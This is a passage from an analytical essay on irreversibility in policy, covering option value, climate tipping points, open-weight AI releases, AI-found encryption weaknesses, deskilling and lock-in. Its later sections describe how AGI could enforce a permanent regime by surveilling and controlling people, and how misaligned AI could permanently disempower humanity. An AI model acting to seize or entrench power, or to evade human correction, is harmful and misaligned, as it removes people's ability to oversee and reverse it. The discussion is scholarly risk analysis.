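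Economists have studied a simpler case, in which people's preferences may change. In a model described by Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Global Environmental Risks*, society divides a fixed stock of a natural resource between two generations. The second generation may get more benefit from the resource than the first would, by a factor of 1 + α with probability *p*, or less, by a factor of 1 − β with probability 1 − *p*. The best division satisfies

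*u*′(c₁) = [*p*(1 + α) + (1 − *p*)(1 − β)] × *u*′(c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts that the two generations consume, and *u*′ is the benefit of one more unit at today's preferences. If the amount in square brackets is 1, the uncertainty makes no difference to the best division.

Suppose that two generations share 100 units of a resource and that doubling consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. If the second generation is equally likely to value the resource 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less, each generation should get 50 units, just as if preferences could not change. If it is equally likely to value the resource 50 per cent more or the same, the first generation should take about 44 units and leave 56. Chichilnisky and Heal conclude that uncertainty about future preferences does not justify conserving more unless there is also a reason to expect that later people will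 value the resource more highly. When there is such a reason, the effect can be considerable. According to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), it is equivalent under certain conditions to a lower discount rate.

This result seriously weakens the claim that people should keep more of everything in case their descendants want it. It is a weaker objection to keeping a variety of things. Westeren points out that nobody can predict whether later people will care more for the White Cliffs of Dover or for the Hungarian steppe, and recommends preserving examples of many different types. The model also assumes that the second generation can only consume what it inherits. If later people could turn an unwanted forest into farmland, they would gain if their preferences shifted towards forests and lose less if their preferences shifted away. Even balanced uncertainty could then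 justify preserving the forest, although this is again an option-value argument, in which the new information is what later people turn out to prefer.

The philosopher Toby Ord applies the argument to civilisation as a whole in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He proposes that once humanity is reasonably safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, it should begin a "long reflection", a period in which people would consider what kind of future is best before committing to one. They would need to be confident enough of the general direction before taking each irreversible step, but would not have to settle every question first. Ord hopes that people would make progress in ethics during this time, so his proposal depends partly on learning. Somebody would also have to stop impatient governments and companies from acting early, and an authority strong enough to do that for a long time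 might be hard to remove.

The main objection to keeping options open is that people can use them badly. Sunstein calls the value of deliberately giving up flexibility, as with a constitution, "precommitment value". He illustrates it with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Regulators might also want binding rules to protect them from interest groups, short-sightedness or weakness of will. Few people today would want their descendants to be able to reintroduce slavery, and a permanent ban seems better than flexibility.

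One reply is that people use the same methods to protect bad arrangements. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment meant to block any later amendment that would let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Those who wanted to protect slavery permanently were morally wrong, and they would have made their mistake much harder to correct. The danger would be greater if AI allowed a government to fix its values more firmly than any constitution can.

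A better reply is that some permanent protections make correction possible. Without free speech, fair elections and independent courts, people cannot easily find or repair a mistake, so someone who values correctability has good reason to entrench these protections. This reply does not cover rights such as freedom from torture, which deserve protection whether or not they help anyone correct anything. The objection succeeds for a short list of such rights. Being unable to revise them would do little harm even if their wording proved imperfect, whereas losing them could be terrible. Legislators can reduce even that small harm by making the rights very hard, but not impossible, to change.

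### Limits, weights and tie-breakers

A *limit* rules out an option whatever its benefits. A *weight* counts against an option, but large enough benefits can outweigh it. A *tie-breaker* matters only when the options are otherwise equal. The table shows which plan a regulator would choose under each rule when comparing an irreversible plan with a reversible one.

| Extra benefit of the irreversible plan | Tie-breaker | Weight of $20 million | Limit |
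|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| $10 million | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| $1 billion | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible |

Worst-case reasoning can justify a limit, but only for catastrophes that people could not recover from and only when precaution would not require them to sacrifice something comparable. The limit must also allow tiny risks. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so a rule against any chance at all would forbid everything. Officials need either a maximum probability or, where they have no probabilities, a test of credibility like Gardiner's. If every available option breaches the limit, officials cannot use it to choose among them, which is another reason to apply it to very few outcomes.

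The authority of future people supports a limit on choices that would leave them as powerless as the man in the pit, except when avoiding such a choice would leave the present generation equally powerless. When a choice would only narrow their options, their authority supports giving that loss more weight the more important the lost options are. Irreplaceability also supports giving weight to a loss, with more for the Sistine Chapel than for a minor painting, but people may reasonably let either one go if saving it would require too great a sacrifice.

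Uncertainty about values usually justifies using irreversibility only as a tie-breaker, because later people may care less about something as easily as they may care more. It justifies giving irreversibility a weight when there is evidence that they will care more, or when a single decision would make mistakes on many moral questions impossible to correct. None of these arguments gives a figure like the $20 million in the table, so a regulator who gives irreversibility a weight must still choose and defend its size.

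## Irreversible change in the climate

A regulator who gives weight to irreversibility has to know which changes are hard to undo, and how hard. Climate scientists have studied this in detail, partly because ice and sediments record how earlier warm periods changed the planet. Climate damage can last because carbon dioxide stays in the air, or because part of the climate system, once disturbed enough, keeps changing by itself.

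### Why warming outlasts emissions

If people stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow, soot and sulphur would wash out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, and most of the methane would break down within about twenty years. Warming from carbon dioxide would hardly fall for centuries. The ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, weakening the greenhouse effect and cooling the surface. But as the deep ocean warmed, it would draw less heat from the surface. In most models the two effects roughly cancel, so the temperature stays near its level when emissions stopped.

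Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. A country that halves its emissions adds to warming half as fast, but the warming it has already caused remains. To cool the planet by half a degree, people would have to remove about 1.1 trillion tonnes from the air. At $100 a tonne, an optimistic price for most methods that store carbon permanently, this would cost around $110 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Spread over a century, that is about 1 per cent of output annually, and future governments might consider it worth paying. But people now remove only about 2 billion tonnes a year, mostly by planting and restoring forests, and at that rate removing 1.1 trillion tonnes would take more than 500 years.

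*Unravelling global patterns of irreversible climate change* (2022) reports widespread changes in temperature and rainfall that remain after greenhouse gas concentrations fall to pre-industrial levels.

### How an ice sheet tips

A tipping point requires an amplifying feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Suppose each metre of height an ice sheet loses causes a further half-metre of melting. That half-metre causes another quarter-metre, and so on, for a total of 2 metres. If each metre caused a further 0.9 metres, the total would be 10. An initial loss of one metre grows to 1/(1 − *f*) metres, where *f* is the further loss that each metre causes. Warming can raise *f* to 1, and the loss then continues until the ice is gone or something else stops it.

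In Greenland the feedback works through altitude. Air is very roughly 6°C warmer for each kilometre lower, so as the ice sheet's surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit et al., 2025) describes a critical height below which this process destroys the ice sheet even if global warming stops or reverses. The collapse would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years and raise sea level by about 7 metres.

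Altitude also explains why cooling may not bring the ice back. Suppose the summer air at sea level is 8°C. At the top of an ice sheet 3 kilometres high, the air is −10°C, and snow survives the summer. If a warm period destroys the ice and the sea-level air later cools back to 8°C, the air over the bare ground, at an altitude of 500 metres, is 5°C, and snow melts there every year. The air would have to cool by another 5°C before a new ice sheet could start to grow. Scientists call this *hysteresis*, meaning that the system does not retrace its path when the original pressure ends.

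The real Greenland is more complicated, since its ice sheet melts and slides away at the low edges, and new ice would start on the mountains. But detailed models also show hysteresis. In one that Lenton and colleagues cite, once southern Greenland has lost enough ice to raise the sea by 0.4 metres, the ice can fully regrow only if greenhouse gas concentrations are below pre-industrial levels, and regrowth takes tens of thousands of years. At the average rate of loss between 2010 and 2022, the whole ice sheet would take about 800 years to lose that much. However, another study suggests that about 0.3 metres of sea-level rise from Greenland may already be unavoidable.

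### What people can undo, and how fast

| Change | If people stop causing it | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | The air clears within weeks | Nothing more, though nobody can reverse the deaths |
| Surface warming | It stays about the same for centuries | Removing about 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each degree |
| Dead coral reefs | They can regrow over a decade or more if the water is cool enough and some coral survives | Bringing warming back towards 1°C, and less fishing and pollution |
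| Ice sheets and the sea-level rise they cause | Past the critical height, the ice melts for millennia | Cooling below pre-industrial temperatures, then tens of thousands of years |
| Extinct species | They do not return | Nobody knows how |

The loss of the Amazon rainforest would last longer than that of the reefs but not as long as that of the ice sheets. If the forest turned into something like savannah, it would have no viable path to recovery for several centuries, even at today's temperatures, according to *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), part of the previous Global Tipping Points report. When a loss lasts that long, governments can only adapt to it and compensate the people it harms, and money for compensation is already scarce, according to the 2023 report.

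A change can be irreversible without any tipping point. Lenton and colleagues find no single threshold for the world's permafrost, or frozen soil. It thaws patch by patch, roughly in step with warming, but much of the carbon it releases will not return to the soil on any timescale that matters to people. Arctic summer sea ice also shrinks in step with warming, but it would largely come back if the Arctic cooled. An official who looked only for tipping points would treat the two alike and miss that the loss of soil carbon is irreversible.

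### Where the thresholds lie

The table gives the 2025 report's estimates of how much warming, compared with pre-industrial times, would tip each system.

| System | Threshold | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.0–1.5°C | Central estimate 1.2°C, which the world has already passed |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4°C | The 2023 report put the upper end at 3.0°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3°C | The report now thinks 1°C may be too high to be safe and suggests a limit of 0.5°C |
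| Amazon rainforest | 1.5–6°C | The 2023 report put the lower end at 2°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat north | 1.4–8.0°C | A collapse would bring severe winters to north-west Europe |

Warming was about 1.4°C when the report appeared, and the report projected 2.2 to 3.4°C later this century under existing policies. The low figures for the Amazon depend largely on deforestation. In one model, regional dieback begins at 3.7 to 4.0°C if people leave the forest standing, but at 1.5 to 1.9°C if they clear 22 to 28 per cent of it. Brazil and its neighbours could therefore make the forest much safer without waiting for the rest of the world to cut emissions.

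With ranges this wide, the risk of having passed a threshold rises gradually with warming, even if the ice has a sharp threshold. If Greenland's threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.4°C, there would be a 23 per cent chance that 1.4°C of warming had passed it, and each further tenth of a degree would add almost 4 percentage points. Lenton and colleagues think the threshold is probably around 1.5°C, so the risk is likely to be rising faster than that now.

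Officials cannot count on a warning either. Some researchers look for signs that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, which may mean it is close to tipping. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) argues that these signs can have other explanations.

### Going over the limit and coming back

Since warming is almost certain to pass 1.5°C, researchers now study *overshoot*, in which the temperature exceeds a limit and later returns to it. The permanent damage from an overshoot depends on how quickly each system responds. A single hot summer can kill a reef, while an ice sheet barely reacts within a few decades. For slow systems, Lenton and colleagues use the rule that if the time above the threshold doubles, the peak excess must fall to a quarter to keep the risk the same. An ice sheet that could survive a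 50-year overshoot peaking 0.8°C above its threshold could survive a 100-year overshoot only if it peaked no more than 0.2°C above. For such a system, the *point of no return*, the last moment when people can still prevent or undo the outcome, comes well after the temperature crosses the threshold.

Lowering the temperature again after a peak would therefore prevent much damage. If warming reached 2°C and stayed there, five major systems would be about as likely as not to tip. If it returned to 1.5°C within a century, the number would fall to three. After a peak of 3°C, a return within a century would cut the number likely to tip from eight to four. Lenton and colleagues doubt, however, that anyone could remove carbon fast enough.

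Some damage would remain even after warming stopped. Coral reefs are virtually certain to pass their tipping point even if warming stops at 1.5°C. Thawed permafrost would go on releasing carbon for centuries. In one experiment, most models showed the Arctic still missing about a million square kilometres of winter sea ice after carbon dioxide had returned to its pre-industrial level. The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets may have thresholds below 1.5°C. Protecting them, which would avoid about 10 metres of eventual sea-level rise, would mean bringing warming below 1°C in the long run. A later review, described in The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends keeping peak warming below 2°C.

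Crossing a tipping point can also make warming more expensive to reverse. Dieback of the Amazon might add 0.2°C to global warming. To cancel that, people would have to remove roughly another 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would cost $44 trillion at $100 a tonne.

### Does talk of tipping points help?

In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop grouping very different phenomena under the term "tipping points". The term suggests change that is abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying, but these traits often do not occur together. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. In some models the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run but not in another with identical emissions, so there is no single temperature at which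 it tips.

Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the term leads to action. Governments tend to act after visible disasters such as floods, but nobody will be able to name the day the West Antarctic ice sheet began to collapse. Many people already mistake the 1.5°C target, which diplomats negotiated, for a physical cliff edge. Some may give up once the world passes it, and others may stop trusting scientists if nothing dramatic happens.

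Tim Lenton, who led the 2025 report, told the news site Grist that the paper misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to define the term and could mislead readers into thinking tipping points don't exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. The 2025 report says that officials often mistake high uncertainty for low probability, as some governments did with pandemics before COVID-19.

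There is little evidence on how the term "tipping point" affects people. In one experiment that Kopp and colleagues cite, participants who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from those who read about gradual climate change in how controllable they thought climate change was. This counts against the claim that talk of tipping points inspires people to act, but it does not support the fear that such talk causes despair.

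The critics have a stronger case on definitions, and some researchers who want to keep the concept have moved toward their position. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) define a tipping event as a lasting, disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying feedback, without requiring it to be abrupt or irreversible. One reason for leaving out irreversibility is that only removing the pressure on a system can show whether it recovers. Another is that a system with no tipping point may also fail to recover promptly because it responds slowly. Since a tipping event can be reversible under this definition, a government deciding what to protect first needs a separate estimate of how long each change would last and what it would cost to reverse.

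### Emissions that existing equipment makes likely

Owners of power stations, steelworks and gas boilers normally expect to use them for decades. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of its usual life, or 850 billion including the plants then planned. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, these emissions would add 0.3 to 0.4°C.

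Owners can still avoid these emissions by closing a plant early, though they would have to write off what it cost to build. Each year the plant runs, some of the emissions become warming that people can reverse only by removing carbon from the air, which costs more than leaving the fuel unburned.

Closing plants early is harder than it appears from the accounts because so much else depends on the plants. Roads, pipelines, laws and habits developed around fossil fuels and reinforce one another, a condition researchers call carbon lock-in. This is a form of *path dependence*, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Sunk cost adds to the difficulty, as it did for the coal plant in the earlier example.

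### Progress that is hard to undo

The same forces can also help cut emissions. In *Irreversibility in climate action*, Le Quéré, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that key elements of climate action are already irreversible, despite the current US administration's efforts to weaken climate policy. Their best evidence is falling costs. According to Lenton and colleagues, the price of solar panels has fallen by a quarter with each doubling of installed capacity. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by about 94 per cent. A hostile government can tax the panels, but engineers around the world would still know how to build them cheaply.

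The Tyndall Centre, the British research centre where the paper originated, also points to legal safeguards in its summary, *Climate progress is gaining irreversible momentum, say researchers*. More than 5,000 climate and energy laws and policies are in force worldwide. When Germany weakened its national enforcement in 2024, several of its states strengthened their own rules. Courts have held governments to their duties, as in the Urgenda case in the Netherlands.

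These safeguards differ in strength. Knowledge of how to make cheap batteries is close to irreversible for everyone. A wind farm will probably run for decades once someone has paid for it, but a parliament can quickly repeal a climate law if it has the votes. *Irreversible progress in climate policy and technology* (Russell, Topping and colleagues, 2025), a briefing note from the conference where the paper began, is more cautious than the later paper. It says there is limited evidence that litigation changes outcomes, and that a shift to clean technology is hard to reverse only while the conditions behind it, such as costs and policies, stay in place. Global carbon dioxide emissions have also kept rising, though by less than 0.5 per cent a year since 2015, compared with about 2 per cent in the decade before. "Irreversible" fairly describes the fall in costs but is too strong for climate action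 as a whole.

People also disagree about which lasting changes are good. Kopp and colleagues recall that in 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure on fossil fuels might reach "a tipping point with irreversible consequences". Campaigners at that year's climate summit hoped it would. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) objects that enthusiasts for positive tipping points often fail to ask who defines "positive", and for whom. A rapid switch to electric cars could cut emissions while reinforcing the exploitation of less powerful communities.

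Climate policy aims to prevent some irreversible changes and bring about others, so governments cannot simply try to avoid irreversibility. They also have to ask what a lasting change would stop later generations from doing, and whether those generations might have good reason to do it. Cheap solar power leaves people free to burn coal if they ever need to. If the Greenland ice sheet melts, however, people will have no way to restore the coastlines they lose.

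## Lock-in and points of no return in AI

A published AI model is hard to take back because it is easy to copy. A model consists mostly of its *weights*, the billions or trillions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some companies keep their weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish them, and anyone can then download, run and build on the model, according to *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

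A company that finds its closed model is dangerous can switch it off or add a safeguard the same day. If it has published the weights, it can delete its own download page, but it doesn't know who has copies, and every copy works as well as the original. No court or government could find them all, so nobody can reverse the release, although people can still limit how others use the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose predecessor had 2.8 trillion weights. A model of that size takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight, so hardly anyone can run it at home. A government could press the firms that rent out large computers to refuse to host it, but that would not stop a foreign state or a criminal group with its own machines.

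A developer can't correct a release afterwards, so it has to take precautions beforehand. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The reduction may not last, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that another model, GLM 5.3, had already turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates.

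The option-value argument favours keeping a model's weights private, because a company can easily reverse that decision by publishing them later. But waiting achieves little if somebody else soon publishes an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. On this measure, a company that kept a new model's weights private permanently would delay public access to open weights of that ability by about three months.

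Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. An overall score is also a poor measure of any single dangerous skill, particularly when a developer has deliberately weakened it.

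A three-month delay is useful if it gives people enough time to prepare. Software companies that need six weeks to repair the flaws a new model can find would be ready, but hospitals that need two years to replace old equipment would not. Some developers' decisions about whether to release their weights also matter more than others'. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If no other open model came between the two, Moonshot could have nearly doubled the gap by keeping its weights private.

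### Weaknesses in encryption

Knowledge can be as hard to take back as a set of released model weights. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) still urged operators of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods.

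The weaknesses are in the mathematics underlying the encryption and have always existed. Publishing a method for exploiting them would be irreversible, but people can replace the encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Replacement doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded, which would stay exposed once someone learned to read them.

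It is harder to decide whether the companies should stop looking for such weaknesses. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked them to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research. The joint statement announced no pause. By 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for one.

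The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, as the AI companies do. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and would not work.

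Their argument depends on how soon a rival would find the same weakness on its own. Suppose replacing the encryption takes two years, and that without the companies' research nobody starts replacing it until a rival begins using the weakness. The table shows how long everyone would be exposed.

| | The rival would need 1 year | The rival would need 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The companies stop looking | 2 years | 2 years |
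| They find the weakness and keep it secret | 1 year | No exposure |
| They find it and the rival steals it after 6 months | 18 months | 18 months |

Research is the better choice in both columns, even if there is a theft, because it warns defenders. The exception is when the rival is slow and defenders would have replaced the encryption within ten years anyway, perhaps because of quantum computers. In that case, the companies would create a danger by giving the rival something to steal.

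By December 2026, however, the defenders had already been warned. Turning a known weakness into a complete attack would help them better judge how urgently they need to act, but the complete attack would be much more valuable to a thief than the weakness alone. Goldwasser's case is therefore stronger for finding unknown weaknesses than for completing attacks on known ones. A pause limited to completing those attacks would also be easy to lift, although nobody could recover the lost time.

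### Skills that people stop using

People can also become dependent on AI without anyone publishing or launching anything dangerous. When they let it do a task, they get less practice and become worse at it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of doctors who used AI for twelve weeks to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When the AI was gone, their detection rate was 21 per cent lower than before. In another study, students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in exams without it.

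Park and colleagues describe the process with an equation for human skill, *H*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence):

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Here *D* is the share of tasks that people leave to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The first term is learning, and it contains 1 − *D* because people learn only from tasks they still do themselves. They learn faster if they have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε keeps learning possible for people who start with no skill. The second term is forgetting, which is fastest when people have a lot of skill and never use it.

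Recovery is slower than decline because people forget fastest at the top of the scale, where learning is slow. With the paper's values of 0.05 for α and 0.01 for ε, and assuming β is also 0.05, the skill of people who leave everything to AI falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in about 12 units of time. If they then stop using AI completely, they need about 43 units to get back to 0.9. People starting from zero need 50 units to reach 0.1 and another 42 to reach 0.5.

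Park and colleagues call the loss of skill practically irreversible, but their equation does not fully support this, since it implies that lost skill is hard but possible to regain. They say in a supplement that regaining half of full skill from zero would take about 2,000 units, but solving the equation gives 92. Their main text gives 77.8, which is consistent with starting just above zero. They also found that recovery takes only 28 units if ε is 0.25, and they recommend keeping ε high through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

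The paper's other equation, which describes how much people delegate, gives a better reason to expect permanence. People leave more to AI when it is better at the task than they are, and when others around them do the same. Someone who has lost a skill therefore has good reason to keep using AI rather than start practising. The figure of 92 units applies only if everyone gives up AI, which few people would choose to do. This is hysteresis, as with Greenland's ice, because full skill and complete dependence can both be stable, and people who have become dependent do not drift back.

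In simulations, human skill collapsed once AI reached about 85 per cent of human expert performance. On a scale where 1 is full competence, average skill generally stayed above 0.8 with AI at 80 per cent or below, but fell to 0.59 at 85 per cent, 0.16 at 90 per cent and less than 0.05 at 95 per cent. Park and colleagues call this the "enrichment paradox", after an ecological model in which a richer food supply makes an animal population less stable. When AI was at 90 per cent, requiring people to work without it one day in five raised their skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and two days in five raised it to 0.53.

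Nobody has observed such a collapse outside a model. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The threshold is 85 per cent only when they simulate 100 people with random differences, and 100 per cent in the equations alone. The model also closely fits the maths scores of 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but those years mostly precede AI chatbots, and the calculation uses internet adoption instead. Changes in teaching or the pandemic may explain part of the decline in scores.

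The hypothesis should at least be testable soon. GPT-4 reached 86 per cent of expert performance in March 2023 by the paper's measure, which is an average over four professional and academic tests. If the threshold exists, researchers who follow the same workers for several years should see skills fall abruptly in the jobs that use AI most.

Losing a skill may not matter if people use the time to learn something else, as most of those who gave up long division did. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. People ended up slightly better off when they put the time they saved into a skill that AI lacked, but both skills collapsed once AI could do both. Losing a skill matters most when people need it to notice AI's mistakes, because without it they cannot judge whether to take a task back.

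### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose power in the same gradual way. The survey *Here Are The Pathways* credits Kulveit and colleagues (2025) with the term *gradual disempowerment*, meaning that small improvements in AI add up to an irreversible loss of human influence over society. The argument starts from the fact that governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI takes over most of their work, people can no longer get much by threatening to strike, resign or refuse to fight, even if no AI system seizes power or malfunctions.

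Suppose a country gets 60 per cent of its tax revenue from wages, and over twenty years that share falls to 10 per cent while companies that run on AI pay most of the rest. At the start, the government would soon run short of money if it ruined the lives of ordinary workers. By the end, it would have more to fear from offending a few companies. Voters could still elect a party that promised to limit AI, but that party would have to explain how it would pay for hospitals and pensions. Reversing any one year's change would have cost little, but reversing all of them together might cost more than any government would accept.

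One reply is that societies can adapt. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) introduces "Silicon Boundaries", levels of AI use beyond which the technology does more to destabilise society than to benefit it. These boundaries can move. Stronger regulation, better digital literacy and robust institutions push them outwards, so that a society can safely use more AI, while weakening institutions bring them closer. The group was not answering Kulveit and colleagues, but its point counts against any claim that people lose control at some fixed level of automation. However, gradual disempowerment would itself weaken institutions, so adaptation is a good answer only while people still have enough influence to insist on it.

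Another reply is that people can keep power without working. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their votes count because most officials, judges and soldiers would refuse to help a government that cancelled elections. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a government could ignore voters much more easily. Automating the police and the army therefore threatens people's ability to reverse course more than automating an office does.

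### How an institution could last for millions of years

Rulers have often tried to make their arrangements permanent, but failed partly because they died, their successors wanted other things, and their officials disobeyed. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all three obstacles. Their definition of lock-in appears in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in so defined differs from irreversibility because it depends on how well an observer could predict the outcome rather than on whether anyone could undo it.

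If the world's most powerful governments agreed on a constitution and wanted it to last, they would first have to preserve its meaning. Later judges can reinterpret a written text, but an AGI trained to understand the constitution could rule on cases its founders never imagined. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

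The governments would then store copies of that AGI in many places. Digital error correction, which detects and repairs damaged data, could keep the copies exact for millions of years. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy them all.

Keeping the working systems loyal is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and their values might shift as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking them against the original. When an important question comes up, the institution restarts an untouched copy and tells it only what it needs to know. The institution can also brief several copies in different ways and let them vote. If each of eleven copies independently had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

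Finally, the institution needs the power to enforce its decisions. Its AI systems would run the army and the police, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. Backup energy sources that do not need sunlight would let it survive the natural disasters most likely to threaten civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

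Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this lock-in is feasible, and leave open how likely it is that anyone would want it. It also depends on developers learning how to give an AGI the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think enough time and effort would probably solve this problem. If developers fail but keep building more capable systems, AI could instead permanently disempower humanity.

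Voting among AIs only protects against errors they make independently. Wei Dai, in a comment on the paper, imagines a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a more efficient way of doing so, but the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share. They would all accept it, and the civilisation would pursue something its founders never intended. The civilisation could ban philosophy to prevent this, but Dai doubts that anyone could design a filter to catch every misleading argument. Finnveden broadly agrees, and replies that repeating the reasoning under many different conditions would help.

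Dai's objection weakens the case for lock-in because it makes the institution's distant future harder to predict. It gives much less reason to think that people could undo the arrangement. An institution that had drifted from its founders' values would still control the army, and the people living under it would be no more able to remove it than before.

### Persistent path dependence

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, which doesn't describe some of the cases that worry him most. A ruling group might be able to change society but never want to, like the legislators in the earlier example who could amend their constitution but don't. The arrangement would still be irreversible for everyone outside the group.

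He also thinks it is not enough to define lock-in as a state that persists. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, the winner's system of government might change many times, but the future could still differ permanently depending on which country had won. His own term covers path-dependent effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. He admits that there is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of path dependence.

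MacAskill describes several mechanisms besides an AGI that enforces a constitution. Leaders might live indefinitely. If Stalin could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Parents and governments might choose the values of the next generation, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AIs. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

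Other mechanisms would remove the disruptions that used to bring regimes down. Once people had invented every possible technology, no new one would upset the balance of power. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. Even if many powers remained, they could hold their positions forever if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first claimed a star system might keep it indefinitely.

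A regime would not need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the point of no return could come well before permanent control is technically possible. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasted 10 years, it would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years. If each period were twice as long as the last, it would have a 12 per cent chance of surviving for ten million years. Even then, the regime would probably fall eventually unless its chance of losing power in each period also fell over time.

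MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either good or worthless, with equal chances. A fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would put the chance of a good future at about 79 or 21 per cent, instead of 50. That is a large change for one century, but it leaves much undecided. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He offers the figure as his own view and does not derive it, so it is more useful as a statement of what he believes than as evidence for it.

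### Would competition and change prevent it?

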